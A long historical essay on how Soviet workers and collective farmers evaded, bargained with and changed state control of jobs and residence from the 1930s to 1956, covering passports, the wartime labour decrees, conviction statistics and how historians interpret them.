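# How people evaded, bargained with and changed centralized job and residence assignment: the Soviet record and what it suggests about allocation by AI

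## How the Soviet state assigned jobs and homes

From the early 1930s until 1991 the Soviet state tried to decide by administrative order where many of its citizens worked and lived. Officials chose the first post of many graduates, recruiters signed up peasants for distant building sites, and between 1940 and 1956 workers who quit without permission faced prosecution. The police controlled who could live in Moscow, Leningrad and eventually several hundred other cities. These were all forms of centralized assignment, in which an authority, rather than the person or the employer, decides who takes which job or lives where.

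People evaded the system by leaving without papers, marrying for residence permits and finding employers who would hire them anyway, and officials rewrote the rules in response. *Escaping in Twentieth-Century Russia* (Siegelbaum and Moch, 2018) describes a continuing contest between the state, which set rules on movement, and migrants, who relied on kin, friends and colleagues to adapt to those rules or get round them. Governments and agencies have now begun to use algorithms to place teachers, doctors and refugees, and the Soviet case offers some sixty years of evidence on what people do when someone else picks their job or home.

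### Most workers found their own jobs

The state never assigned every job. In 1974 about 86 percent of new industrial workers in the Russian republic, the largest of the fifteen Soviet republics, found their jobs without organized help, the same share as in 1968. The figure comes from *The National Politics of Labor Policy* (Grossman 1977), a paper by a CIA analyst who worked from Soviet decrees and journals. Most jobseekers read notice boards or asked at the factory. The state influenced them largely through pay. It fixed wage rates for the whole country and set them higher in heavy industry and in places with poor living conditions.

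The state used compulsion on particular groups, and more heavily in some periods than in others. Graduate assignment (*raspredelenie*), which required graduates to work in an assigned post for a fixed number of years, lasted longest. In 1975 it covered nearly 1.2 million people, about 63 percent of those finishing universities and technical colleges. The rest had studied in the evening or by correspondence and could look for work themselves. Under Stalin the state also drafted teenagers into vocational schools and farmers into industry, and it used prisoners in mining, construction and logging. Until the 1970s most members of collective farms, which were cooperatives in name only, had no internal passport and so could not legally settle in a town.

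Organized recruitment (*orgnabor*) was a milder method, in which state recruiters signed workers to contracts for distant or short-staffed enterprises. By Grossman's figures, it supplied at least half of industry's new workers in 1929–37, 13 percent in 1950, and about 4 percent in the Russian republic by 1972. The early figures are probably too high. Grossman credits recruiters with moving about 5.5 million people off the farms in 1931, but Potapova (2026), in *State Regulation of Otkhodnichestvo in the First Half of the 1930s*, gives almost the same number, 5.45 million, for all peasants who left for outside work that year. Potapova also notes that statisticians counted only organized recruits from 1933 onwards. At Magnitogorsk, a giant steel town then being built, more than half of the people who arrived in 1931 came on their own, according to Siegelbaum and Moch.

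### The rules in order of date

The Soviet government first tried to assign labor centrally during the civil war. The Council of People's Commissars' *Decree on Compulsory Labor* (1920) made the whole working population liable for tasks such as fuel gathering, road repair and snow clearing, and allowed the government to move workers wherever it needed them. The offences listed in the decree included desertion from work and the use of false documents, so the government evidently expected evasion. Controls then loosened. A law of January 1922 gave citizens of Russia the right to travel freely within it, according to a review of Albert Baiburin's *The Soviet Passport* on the historians' forum H-Soz-Kult.

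Collectivization ended this freedom. As the state forced peasants into collective farms, millions left for the towns, and the urban population rose from 31.8 million in 1931 to nearly 38.4 million in 1933 (Ablazhey 2026, *Causes and Specifics of the Migration Crisis in Cities*). On 27 December 1932 the government introduced an internal passport stamped with a propiska, the permit its holder needed to live legally at an address. The government's stated aims were to count the urban population better and to rid the towns of people without "socially useful" work. The political police ran the operation (Gregory, *Lenin's Brain*), and people with no right to a passport had to leave the main cities or face arrest.

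The new rules divided the country into three zones. Restricted cities, such as Moscow, limited new residence permits and shut out whole categories of people. Ablazhey counts 30 of these cities in the first wave and 340 by the late 1940s. In ordinary towns a passport was enough. In the countryside most people had no passport.

Controls on work followed. From 1933 graduates were legally required to take the post the state assigned them. The Council of People's Commissars' *Labor Booklets*, a decree of 20 December 1938, required every employee to have a work book that listed education, trade, each change of job and the reason for it. Management kept the book until the worker's dismissal. In June 1940 the government made quitting without permission a crime, and it repealed that law in April 1956. Sokolov's *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry* attributes the retreat to the ineffectiveness of force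 in the workplace rather than to the new leaders' personalities.

A statute of August 1974 gave collective farmers a general right to passports, but the authorities took until about 1981 to issue them all. According to H-Soz-Kult, farmers still needed their supervisors' permission to leave the farm. The propiska requirement formally ended in October 1991, two months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but Russia kept using the 1974 registration rules until 1995.

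Historians disagree about how far these controls kept people in place. Ablazhey finds that passports cut migration to the cities sharply in 1933 and 1934, but that it was back at its earlier level in 1935. The Migration Policy Institute judges that the propiska did not significantly inhibit migration between the Soviet republics after the war. Buckley (1995) argues in *The Myth of Managed Migration* that passports and permits worked much like market signals, in that they changed what people saw as the advantages and disadvantages of a move. On that view, the rules made some moves harder, but people who wanted to move badly enough still did, which would help explain such findings.

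### Who held which lever

At least six kinds of body shared the power to assign people to jobs and homes, and each relied on others.

| Who | What they controlled | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Central planners | National wage rates; the share of graduates for each industry and region | Enterprises' own statements of how many workers they needed |
| Ministries | Their enterprises and many vocational schools | The planners' quotas |
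| Enterprises | Hiring, work books, dormitory beds, requests for workers' permits | The police, for the permit itself |
| Police | Passports, the propiska, expulsion from restricted cities | Employers' requests and their notes of hiring and dismissal |
| Collective farm chairmen and boards | Certificates allowing a member to leave | Enough hands to meet the farm's production plan |
| University commissions | Which graduate took which post | The distribution plan approved in Moscow |

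A person's job, residence permit and housing depended on one another. No one could lawfully take a job in a city without a permit, or propiska, and the police would register a newcomer from the countryside only if an employer asked them to. A legal address usually meant a bunk in the employer's dormitory, since there was little room anywhere else. According to Sokolov, the average worker at a large Moscow car plant had 4.5 square metres of living space in 1940. A worker who lost the job could therefore also lose the bed and the right to be in the city. This dependence gave enterprises something to bargain with, and some later obtained quotas of temporary permits for outsiders, whom Muscovites called *limitchiki*, or limit workers.

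Some of these links were secret. When the government revised the registration rules in 1974, it published four of the ten points and gave no sign that there were more. *Official Documents, ’72-74* (1974), in the underground human rights bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, summarized the rest. One unpublished point barred people with certain criminal convictions from registering in listed areas, and another barred employers there from hiring them. A third point kept Moscow under separate rules dating from 1964.

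### One villager's papers

Darya, an invented collective farmer, wants a job at a Leningrad textile mill in October 1934. Under the rules that Potapova reconstructs from decrees and police circulars, she would have gone through the following steps.

She starts at the farm, where the chairman has a production plan to meet and little wish to lose a worker. She cannot lawfully leave without a certificate from the farm or the village authorities, or a contract with a factory recruiter, registered at the farm. The contract would also bring her family some tax relief. She gets the certificate and takes it to the district police, who issue a passport valid for one year.

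The mill's personnel office writes the date of hiring in her passport. The Leningrad police then register her for three months, and renew the registration each quarter only if the mill's management applies for it. After a year she can exchange the passport for an ordinary three-year one tied to her new address. If she quits or the mill dismisses her, management enters that date too, and the police can expel her from the city at once. From January 1939 the mill would also hold her work book.

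The farm, the police at home, the mill and the police in Leningrad have all handled her papers by now. Any of them could have stopped her or broken the rules to let her through.

### Two kinds of failure

An information problem is a failure that would disappear if the allocator knew the relevant facts. In Magnitogorsk, for example, officials had about 250,000 inhabitants on their books before the passport campaign but could document only about 75,000 during it. Ablazhey takes the gap as evidence that the campaign drove people away, but she also finds that city authorities had contradictory ideas of how many people lived in their cities and often had no plan or map of what people had built. Officials could not plan housing or food supplies well with such figures.

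An incentive problem is a failure that would remain even with full knowledge, because someone gains by not complying with a rule or not carrying it out. Factory directors in the 1930s knew it was illegal to hire peasants without papers. Potapova concludes that they did so anyway because they feared missing their production targets. Siegelbaum and Moch add that employers had another motive, since they did not have to build housing for people who turned up on their own.

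One kind of failure can cause the other. Sokolov notes that managers concealed absences when it suited them, which kept the authorities above them uninformed.

### What the evidence is, and how it can mislead

Most of what historians now know about the system comes from files that the state declassified in the early 1990s. Older histories said the state introduced passports because it feared that starving peasants would flood the towns. Kessler (2023), in *A.K. Baiburin The Soviet Passport*, another review of Baiburin's book, writes that the declassified files pointed much more to a drive to purge the cities of people the regime thought unreliable. But Ablazhey reports that most specialists still trace the passports to the ruin of the countryside and the flight and food shortages that followed.

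Files also use the categories of the officials who wrote them. Potapova shows that in the early 1930s clerks used one word, *otkhodnik* (seasonal migrant), both for villagers who went to town for a season's wages and for families running from hunger and arrest. A count of *otkhodniki* therefore mixes the two groups. Files also record the official rules, which ordinary people often could not read. People acted instead on what they saw happen to their neighbours, an unwritten code that Baiburin calls "Legal System 2".

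Court statistics show how often the law was enforced, not how often people broke it, so they are less firm than they look. Sokolov gives 1.77 million convictions for absence and lateness in 1940 and fewer than 150,000 in 1952. Workers' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much. Managers hid offences, and in 1951 the government moved most such cases from the courts to workplace discipline. Sokolov reads the wartime figures as a guide to the state's priorities in allocating labour. Figures on passport offences need the same caution. Paavle (2011), in *Ebaühtlane ühtne süsteem*, a study of the passport system, points out that they come from crime statistics that have well-known defects and were all secret from 1929.

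Soviet economists and sociologists also surveyed workers and published labour statistics, and Grossman's 86 percent figure comes from a Soviet labour journal. These sources cover people who never went to court, but the researchers wrote within official limits. Grossman observes that Soviet assessments of the labour exchanges never used the word "unemployment", and quotes one that describes manpower as "temporarily distracted" from work. Workers answering a survey could safely complain about wages or housing, but had good reason not to mention bribes.

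Interviews are often the best source on bribes, favours and sham marriages. Baiburin interviewed sixty-four former passport holders, and Kessler considers the chapters based on those interviews the most original in the book. Sixty-four interviews can establish that a trick existed and how it worked, but not how common it was, and the interviewees were often recalling events from decades earlier. Western researchers could not freely question people inside the Soviet Union, so they relied on those who had left. The emigrants of the 1970s were disproportionately Jewish, urban and well educated, and all of them had wanted to leave or had followed relatives who did. Their testimony is likely to be better on Moscow permits and university placements than on life on a collective farm.

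## Workers who left when quitting was a crime, 1940–1956

On 26 June 1940 the Soviet government made it a crime to leave a job without the director's permission. In December 1941, six months into the war with Germany, it began to treat workers who left war factories as deserters. By the end of 1945 courts and military tribunals had handed down more than nine million convictions under the two decrees. Workers kept leaving anyway, and many found another factory whose managers were glad to have them.

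### The two decrees

The June decree (reproduced in English in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hours Lengthened and Freedom to Change Work Lost*) lengthened the working day, in most cases to eight hours, and forbade workers and clerks to quit or change employer unless the director agreed. The director had to agree only if the worker was too ill for any suitable job at the plant, was retiring on a pension or had won a place at a college. Anyone else who left faced two to four months in prison. Workers absent without good reason faced up to six months of corrective labour, served at their own workplace with up to a quarter of their wages withheld. Sokolov notes that a ruling of January 1939 already counted arriving twenty minutes late as absence.

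The decree also barred directors from dismissing people for absence, so a worker who wanted to leave could no longer stay at home until the factory fired him. Directors who failed to prosecute a quitter, or who hired one who had left another workplace, could stand trial themselves.

The decree of 26 December 1941 was far harsher. *Soviet Criminal Legislation on Labour Crimes* (Khatanzeiskaia, 2024) traces its history through party and state archives. The decree mobilized everyone in the aircraft, tank, weapons, ammunition, naval shipbuilding and military chemical industries for the duration of the war. Leaving a plant in these industries became labour desertion, which was tried by military tribunals and carried a sentence of five to eight years. The government added coal and oil in June 1942, the railways in August, steel and textiles in October, and the civilian staff of the labour camps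 in November. By 1946 the decree covered more than seven million people.

### Counting the convictions

The table gives convictions in thousands. The figures for 1940 and 1953–55, and those for war industry from 1946 on, come from Khatanzeiskaia, and the rest come from Sokolov.

| Year | Quitting (June decree) | Absence or lateness (June decree) | Leaving war industry (December decree) |
|---|---|---|---|
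| 1940, from July | 322 | 1,770 | – |
| 1941 | 311 | 1,458 | – |
| 1942 | 297 | 1,275 | 121 |
| 1943 | 160 | 962 | 383 |
| 1944 | 168 | 893 | 321 |
| 1945 | 117 | 942 | 93 |
| 1946 | 144 | 861 | 64 |
| 1947 | 216 | 684 | 53 |
| 1948 | 250 | 565 | 24 |
| 1949 | 268 | 517 | – |
| 1950 | 209 | 514 | – |
| 1951 | 134 | 315 | – |
| 1952 | 180 | 148 | – |
| 1953 | 137 | 107 | – |
| 1954 | 163 | 96 | – |
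| 1955, to June | 92 | 45 | – |

Most of these people had missed work or come late. Quitters and deserters accounted for about a quarter of the convictions through the end of 1945. A worker convicted twice was presumably counted twice, so there were fewer people than convictions.

There are two official totals of convictions for July 1940 to the end of 1945. The Justice Commissariat, which ran the courts, counted 9,552,912, and the prosecutors counted 9,074,863. Khatanzeiskaia prints both without explaining the gap of 478,049, but her figures account for it. The two bodies' counts for 1940 differ by 402,912, and tribunal cases under the December decree add another 122,029 to the gap. In the other years, the prosecutors' figures for the June decree are slightly higher than the Commissariat's, which narrows the gap by about 47,000.

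The prosecutors' figure for 1940, 1,688,526, is almost certainly incomplete. In mid-November the chief prosecutor, Bochkov, reported 1,577,459 convictions so far, or about 11,000 a day. The courts would have had to slow abruptly to about 2,400 a day for the year to end at 1,688,526. If they had kept up their earlier pace, they would have reached 2.09 million, which is what the Justice Commissariat recorded. Gorshenin, a later chief prosecutor, gave the number as 1,955,790 by 1 January 1941 in another memorandum. The higher total of 9.55 million is therefore the better one to use.

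### How a case got lost

A case against a quitter or absentee had to pass from the timesheet to the personnel office, then to the prosecutor, the court and the police, before the worker went to prison or lost any pay. People at every stage let cases drop, starting within weeks of the June decree.

A case against a worker was easiest to stop on the shop floor. Managers excused absences by giving workers two or three days of unpaid leave. By the end of July 1940 the party's Central Committee was already complaining that absentees and the directors who covered for them went unpunished. After the war, some timesheets listed absent workers as present.

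Even if a manager recorded the offence, the case might not reach court. Directors left the paperwork to their personnel departments, which sent it to court late or not at all. In August 1940 the government ordered directors to send each file by the day after the offence was established. In April 1949, workers at one mine in the Donbas coalfield committed 127 absences, and the courts received papers on 11 people. A miner named Chagin was absent from 1 to 8 March and again on 12 and 13 March, but management did not issue the order to prosecute him until 5 April.

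Some officials supplied false papers. At the aluminium plant in Stalinsk, in western Siberia, the head of personnel and a colleague used forged certificates of illness or unfitness for work to release or hide about a hundred deserters. The head of personnel got ten years and his colleague five.

Judges were reluctant too. In the summer of 1940 they delayed cases, gave suspended sentences or public reprimands, and called the accused's workmates as defence witnesses. The government responded by removing lay assessors from these trials, so that judges sat alone, and by dismissing the chief prosecutor, Pankratiev. Sentences became harsher, and the share of those sent to prison who got the two-month minimum fell from 62 percent in August to 13.5 percent by November. But courts still hid delays. In October 1942 inspectors found that clerks were recording the date a file reached the court office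 rather than the date the court received it.

Meanwhile, the runaway worker had usually found another job. New employers hired people without release papers, and in June 1944 the government complained that prosecutors were not charging the managers who did this.

In the last stage, the police searched for the accused deserter. An order of October 1942 gave them five days. If they failed, they reported this in writing and the tribunal tried him in his absence. Tribunals in the Urals military district convicted 22,104 people in absentia in 1942, and the authorities found 1,422 of them. Khatanzeiskaia prints this as 5.1 percent, but the two counts give 6.4 percent. In the Volga district they found 646 of 12,004, and in Chelyabinsk province, in the first half of the year, none of 719.

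These very low rates understate the risk a deserter faced, because they leave out people tried in person. The Urals tribunals dealt with 35,120 people, of whom they tried about 13,000 in person. Including the 1,422 found later, about two in five of the people whose cases reached a tribunal ended up in the authorities' hands. The risk for someone thinking of leaving was lower than that, because many cases never reached a tribunal. At the Uralmash engineering works, 1,172 people left illegally in four months of 1942, and the tribunals convicted 448.

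The government twice ordered an end to trials in absentia, in June 1944 and again in August 1945. Courts now had to suspend a case until the police found the accused, and the police often only certified that he no longer lived at his last address. The number of suspended cases grew from 6,037 in July 1945 to 134,628 at the start of 1947, 700,049 at the start of 1949 and about a million by the end of 1950. Part of that growth came from the ban itself, because cases that would once have ended in a conviction in absentia now stayed open. But new cases of quitting also rose, from 219,359 in 1945 to 644,084 in 1948. By the end of the decade, Khatanzeiskaia writes, deserters could get another job without much worry.

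### Plants 24 and 28

In the summer of 1944, two Moscow plants that wanted skilled fitters and turners took them from Plant 120, an aircraft-industry plant in Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. Plant 28 took on 24 of these workers and plant 24 took on 19. Investigators also found that plant 24's tool shop had another 25 runaways from other factories.

The organizer at plant 28 was Rygin, a state security captain who worked as an assistant to the director. He needed a lawful reason for the runaways to be in Moscow, so he made a deal with Colonel Petrov, who ran the army recruitment office in a nearby district. Petrov registered the men as if the state had mobilized them for the plant. In return, Rygin sent him less skilled workers.

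Rygin also helped hire Reshetnikov, a former shop head at the Nizhny Tagil plant, who had arrived in Moscow without a release certificate or a work book. Reshetnikov got the same rank in his new job, then wrote to his old subordinates, urging them to desert and promising to help them find places. Twenty deserted, and his new plant hired some of them.

When a military investigator came to plant 24 to arrest a deserter named Vorobyov, the chief engineer told the head of the tool shop to take the man off his bench and hide him in the factory yard. The timesheet then showed that Vorobyov had left the plant that day. The investigator soon discovered the deception. Rygin's protégé Reshetnikov, two managers from plant 24 and several others went to labour camps.

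Everyone in this arrangement gained except the plant in Nizhny Tagil, fifteen hundred kilometres away. Like the directors who hired peasants without papers in the 1930s, the Moscow managers were short of workers and had targets to meet. Soviet managers in any case liked to keep spare workers. They could be tried for hiring deserters, but Khatanzeiskaia finds that punishment was haphazard and depended on region, rank and connections. A shop head in Dneprodzerzhinsk who hid 32 deserters faced charges, while others did the same for years.

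### Kragh's four limits

In *Stalinist Labour Coercion during World War II* (2011), the economic historian Martin Kragh names four limits on the enforcement of the labour laws: collusion, search costs, administrative congestion and convictions in absentia.

In Moscow, workers colluded with their new employers. Both wanted the move, and neither had any reason to report it. Old employers could also have reasons to keep quiet. After the war, factory managers delayed prosecutions because they feared that more charges would drive more people away.

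The police had to search for deserters, and a successful search gained them only one more prisoner. The country was large, its population was on the move during the war, and a deserter might be in a village or in a factory that was hiding him. Even in peacetime, in 1955, the courts suspended the cases of 150,000 people who had disappeared, and the authorities did not look for them because of the expense.

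The decrees created so many offences that the courts became congested. Inspectors in 1942 found that cases under the June decree made up about 60 percent of all cases in the ordinary courts. At least 23 percent of cases ran past their deadlines, and higher courts overturned about 44 percent of sentences on appeal. Officials working in a hurry also pursued the wrong people. Of 734 desertion files from a car plant in the Gorky region, prosecutors had to drop 137. Ten of the supposed deserters were ill, eighteen were in the army and eight were students. Prosecutors dropped another 53 because the workers had been living in the workshops without proper clothes or shoes.

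Tribunals could convict deserters in absentia, which let each office show that it had done its duty without overcoming the other three limits. The director reported the desertion, the prosecutor forwarded the file and the tribunal passed sentence, while the deserter worked somewhere else. The number of convictions therefore made the campaign look more successful than it was. In the first half of 1942 tribunals convicted an average of 2,652 people a month. In December, after the order that gave the police five days to search, they convicted 29,508.

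### Whether fear kept people at work

The best evidence that the June decree worked comes from the iron and steel industry. Sokolov reports that 6.6 percent of its workers left each month just before the decree, and 1.9 percent by the end of 1940. He concludes that the harsh measures reduced turnover as the government intended.

A fall that large in six months is hard to put down to chance, but it may overstate how many people the decree stopped from quitting. Dismissals for absence made up 4.2 points of the 6.6 percent, and the decree abolished them. Other departures ran at about 2.4 percent a month before the decree and fell no lower than 1.9 after it. Some of those dismissed had probably missed work on purpose so that they could leave, so abolishing dismissals did hold people in place. Others had been bad workers of the kind factories now had to keep. Sokolov notes that manual workers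 in the industry also earned 11 percent more in 1940, which would have given them another reason to stay.

The effect did not last. In 1947, with both decrees in force for much of industry, annual turnover reached 64 percent in construction, 54 percent in coal mining, 40 percent in oil and 36 percent in metallurgy. Metallurgy is a fairer comparison with 1940 than construction is. Its 36 percent a year comes to about 3 percent a month, well above the 1.9 percent of late 1940 but less than half the rate before the decree. The year was unusual because there was a famine and people displaced by the war were trying to get home, some of them legally. Coercion may have held turnover below what it would otherwise have been, but it did not stop workers from leaving.

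Historians have drawn opposite conclusions from such evidence. Kodintsev (2022), in *Historiography of Labour Crimes in the USSR*, calls the December decree a complete failure that met none of its stated aims. He reports that Peter Solomon, who wrote the standard work on Stalin's courts, thought the June decree survived beyond 1941 partly because it was relatively effective. Donald Filtzer, a historian of Soviet workers, judged that the decrees failed after the war, and blamed hunger, sabotage by local bosses, corruption and police who quietly sympathized with the workers. Biryukova (2025), in *The Activity of Military Tribunals of the NKVD Troops*, argues that the tribunals helped strengthen discipline in the defence plants and mines of Kemerovo province, a coal and steel region.

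Part of the disagreement is about what the decrees were for. If they were meant to keep each worker at an assigned plant, they worked poorly. But fear of prison could also have made people work harder for less money, which turnover figures would not show.

### The price of fear

*In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) presents an economic model of this second possibility, based on Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 theory of unemployment. In that theory, an employer who cannot watch everyone has to pay enough to make a job worth keeping, so that a worker caught slacking has something to lose. In the Soviet version, the worker is sent to a camp instead of losing his job.

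In the simplest case, where nobody ever leaves the camp, the lowest wage that prevents slacking is

w = e + g + re/q

Here e is the wage that would just make up for the worker's effort, g is how good or bad life in the camp is, r is the rate at which people discount the future, and q is the rate at which slackers are caught. If camp life is bad enough, g is negative. Suppose e = 10, g = −4, r = 0.1 and q = 0.5. The wage is then 10 − 4 + 2 = 8, which is less than the 10 that would make up for the effort. A harsher camp lowers the wage further. The state keeps the difference and can spend it on factories or weapons. On this account, the camps could be useful to Stalin even if the prisoners produced nothing, because having camps let the state pay everyone else less.

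Miller and Smith then allow for fixed sentences and for arbitrary arrests. If a sentence lasts s years, and the state imprisons people who have done nothing wrong at a rate a, the wage becomes roughly

w = e + g + (a + 1/s)e/q

A worker who may go to prison whatever he does has less to lose by slacking, so arbitrary arrests force the state to pay higher wages. Miller and Smith conclude that the terror of the late 1930s and the careless use of the labour laws made no economic sense, and attribute both to Stalin's fear of losing power. Errors such as treating Gorky workers who were in hospital or in the army as deserters would have weakened the threat of punishment.

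By the formula, the December decree should also have been a much stronger deterrent than the other decree, because 1/s is 0.2 for a five-year sentence and 4 for a three-month one. But everything in that bracket is divided by q, the chance of being caught. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first example doubles the wage from 8 to 16.

The model fits the archives least well here, because Miller and Smith treat q as a given, whereas in the factories it depended on managers, judges and policemen who often preferred not to catch anyone. Raising the penalty could lead officials to report fewer offences. The model also deals with slacking at work rather than leaving for a better job, and Miller and Smith calibrate it to archival figures without testing it against wages. It does show that the decrees could have served the state's purposes without keeping people where the state had put them.

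According to estimates in a summary of the model on the economics site VoxEU, the state under Stalin imprisoned about half a percent of the civilian workforce each year, for all offences, and nearly 3 percent of the working population was in the camps at any one time.

### Were half the prisoners quitters?

The June 1940 law is very hard to reconcile with Sokolov's claim that half of the Gulag's 2.5 million inmates in 1950 were there under it. Miller and Smith repeat the claim, citing Sokolov. If it were true, the labour laws would have been the main source of prisoners in the postwar camps.

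The June decree sent people to prison only for quitting, and for no more than four months. Courts convicted 208,962 quitters in 1950. If each had served two to four months, about 35,000 to 70,000 would have been in prison at a time. Zemskov's *Demography of Prisoners, Special Settlers and Exiles* (1999) gives a total of 2,760,095 prisoners in camps, colonies and prisons on 1 January 1950, so quitters would have made up between 1 and 3 percent of the total. Adding the roughly 210,000 people convicted under the December decree after the 1945 amnesty would raise the share to only about 10 percent, even if all of them were still serving sentences.

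Other figures support this. The July 1945 amnesty marking the victory over Germany freed 221,719 people held under the December decree and only 7,388 held under the June one. Sokolov himself says that almost a million inmates in the early 1950s were serving terms under laws against theft and other ordinary crime, and Zemskov counts about 600,000 political prisoners in 1952. Those two groups are too large for the inmate population to have also included well over a million quitters.

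Sokolov may have confused prisoners with convictions. According to Khatanzeiskaia, the June decree accounted for close to half (44.7 percent) of all criminal convictions in 1950. Most people convicted under the decree were absentees who kept their jobs but lost part of their pay.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. Khatanzeiskaia writes that tens of thousands died in cells while awaiting trial under the December decree. The only count she cites is 454 deaths in eight months of 1943, from earlier work by Kodintsev. Kodintsev writes that tens of thousands were held in prison awaiting a verdict and that some of them died before it came.

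### Whether evasion helped the system survive

Many people broke the labour laws, and many officials helped them. Oleg Khlevniuk, a historian of Stalinism who has worked extensively on labour deserters, argues that this evasion partly weakened the Soviet state but also strengthened it to some degree, even though the state demanded complete obedience. *Listening to the Soviet Union's "Silent" Majority* (Khlevniuk 2023) describes people evading wartime labour duties to survive and make life less hard, not necessarily out of conscious opposition.

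Much in the record supports him. Sokolov notes that many deserters were working, but not where the state had put them. A turner who left Nizhny Tagil for Moscow still made parts for the war effort, possibly in a place that needed him more. People who would have starved in one dormitory could move to a better one. And a worker who had managed to leave had less reason to protest.

But evasion could do this only when the runaway took another job, and many did not. *The Labor System in Crisis*, a book chapter on wartime mobilization, reports that hundreds of thousands of newly mobilized workers fled home, while others fell ill or starved to death. By 1943 local councils, collective farms and industry were fighting over the workers who remained, and the committee responsible for distributing them had vast backlogs of unmet requests. Sokolov describes many deserters as recent graduates of vocational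 schools who said they had to look after elderly parents or the family plot, and brought letters from neighbours and hospital staff as evidence. Their leaving may have kept their families alive, but it also deprived the war plants of labour.

Khlevniuk's qualification "to a certain degree" is therefore important. Evasion repaired some of the damage from bad placements, but it hurt the factories with the worst conditions, which could neither keep their workers nor openly compete for new ones.

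### What the prosecutors told the leadership

Stalin's government knew why people left because its prosecutors repeatedly told it. In June 1942 Bochkov wrote to members of the State Defence Committee, the small body that ran the war, that absence and quitting had increased. He mainly blamed terrible living conditions and low pay.

In March 1943 Shkiriatov, a senior official of the party's disciplinary commission, sent the leadership a report on the December decree. It described dormitories for young workers that were dirty and damp, with cracked walls and ice inside, and rations too small to live on. Shkiriatov recommended that directors find and report each deserter's exact new address by the following day, which was impossible.

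Bochkov wanted factory directors, rather than the courts, to deal with offenders. In April 1943 he told Molotov, Stalin's deputy, that the courts had convicted more than five million people and that a criminal record was losing its meaning. At one ammunition plant, convictions for absence over less than fifteen months equalled 40.7 percent of the workforce. Bochkov said that cutting an absentee's bread ration had a much greater effect than sending him to court. This suggests that even people who favoured punishment had reason to think the courts a poor deterrent, though cutting rations was not a humane alternative, since many of these workers were already hungry.

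His deputy Safonov took the argument to Stalin in June 1946. He wrote that corrective labour amounted to a fine paid in instalments, and he proposed replacing it with ordinary fines, lost bonuses and, for repeated absence, the loss of annual leave. Soon afterwards Beria, one of Stalin's closest associates, proposed cancelling the December decree altogether. He expected many workers in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East to leave once they could, and he wanted to keep them with pay rises of 15 to 20 percent, cheap houses, loans and extra sugar. The State Planning Committee and the Finance Ministry objected to the cost, and Stalin adopted neither plan.

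Making people want to stay would have cost money, and higher wages would have come out of the Finance Ministry's budget. The penalties also caused losses, because they filled the courts and took workers out of factories that were short of them. But those losses were spread across many budgets, so the penalties looked free.

### How the law ended

The government cancelled the December decree, a wartime measure, on 31 May 1948, three years after the war ended. Two days later it adopted a separate decree under which it exiled collective farmers who did too few days' work. The June decree stayed in force. In July 1949 Gorshenin told Stalin that prosecution had not reduced the number of people quitting, and in January 1951 he suggested replacing criminal penalties for absence with a fine, while keeping them for quitting.

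A decree of 14 July 1951 largely followed his suggestion. Managers and worker-run workplace tribunals now dealt with most absences, and the harshest penalty was dismissal. Only repeated absence, or absence lasting several days, could still go to court. Quitting still carried two to four months in prison. Convictions for absence fell so far that in 1952, for the first time, the courts convicted more people for quitting than for absence.

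Stalin died in 1953, but the party leadership did not seriously discuss full repeal until January 1955. It asked fifteen republican and regional party committees for their views, and thirteen supported repeal. So did twenty ministries, although five of them wanted to improve workers' housing first. The leadership went ahead with repeal even though quitting was rising again, from about 21,000 cases a quarter in 1954 to 26,000 in 1955.

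The decree of 25 April 1956 ended criminal liability for quitting and absence, stopped all pending cases and annulled past convictions (reproduced in *Khrushchev Restores Freedom of Employment*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). Its preamble attributed the change to workers' growing consciousness and prosperity and did not mention sixteen years of evasion.

From then on a worker could leave after two weeks' notice, but he lost his record of uninterrupted service and could not draw sickness benefit until he had spent six months in the new job. The decree excused people who left because of illness, study, a spouse's transfer to another area or, in some cases, the care of a baby. The state now discouraged leaving with these modest losses instead of punishing it as a crime, so police no longer had to search for people who left and managers had nothing to hide.

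Compulsion returned in another form on 4 May 1961, when the Russian republic adopted a decree against people who avoided "socially useful work". According to Siegelbaum's *Anti-Parasite Law*, a court could banish them to a designated place for two to five years. Until September 1965, a meeting of workers at a factory or farm could do the same. The decree did not tie anyone to a particular employer, and a worker could comply by taking almost any job. But the authorities could use it against people who had no job, including dissidents whose dismissal they had arranged.

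## Collective farmers who left without passports

A factory worker who quit under Stalin broke the law, but he usually had a passport to show his next employer. Most collective farmers had none, yet millions of them left for the towns. Many went with the help of the state's own recruiters, schools and army, which competed with the farms for young people.

### Who could get a passport

Rules issued in April 1933 gave passports to everyone aged sixteen or over in cities, in workers' settlements, on state farms (which paid wages) and on large construction sites. Other villagers qualified if they lived within 100 kilometres of Moscow or Leningrad, within 50 kilometres of Kiev, Kharkov and a few other cities, or near the western border. In September 1937 a deputy police commissar told Molotov that "the whole population" now had passports, about 50 million people, according to *The Soviet Passport*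 by Albert Baiburin. The country had more than 160 million inhabitants. Many of the rest were children, but most collective farmers also had no passports.

Drivers and mechanics at the machine-tractor stations, state depots that did the farms' heavy fieldwork, were villagers with passports. Sokolov (1991) reports in *From the Countryside to the Cities* that a quarter of them, or 100,000 to 200,000 people, left for the cities between 1934 and 1939. They also had skills that towns wanted, so the passport was probably not the only reason they left.

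Everyone else in the village depended on certificates. A certificate from the village council covered a short absence, which the rules of 1953 limited to thirty days. For anything longer, a farmer had to use a certificate from the farm to get a passport, as the invented Darya did. In *Collectivization as a national downfall*, Mariya Retunskaya, who was born in a village in the Altai region in 1910, recalled in 1999 that "nobody would issue it", because the farm wanted to keep its workers.

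### Bargaining with the chairman

The chairman who signed or refused these certificates also had a say in whether members who worked too little were expelled from the farm or taken to court. But he had to live among these people and needed them to bring in the harvest. *Exile and Discipline*, Lévesque's (2006) archival study of postwar farm discipline, quotes an inspector who complained that chairmen "do not want to spoil their relationships with peasants" and so kept evidence from the courts. Other officials found that many people who avoided farm work came from the families of chairmen and farm administrators.

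Collective farms needed fewer workers in winter than in summer, so chairmen and members could bargain over leave. In 1947 only half of able-bodied members did any work for their farm in January, while all of them did in August. A chairman could let people earn money elsewhere in winter without losing much farm work, provided they came back for the harvest.

His main threat was expulsion, because an expelled member lost the right to a private plot, and many families lived off their plots. But the law granted plots to households, not individuals, and made no provision for taking one from a whole household. A son could therefore work in a factory while his mother stayed on the farm, and the family would keep its plot. Officials called people who lived this way "sham" collective farmers.

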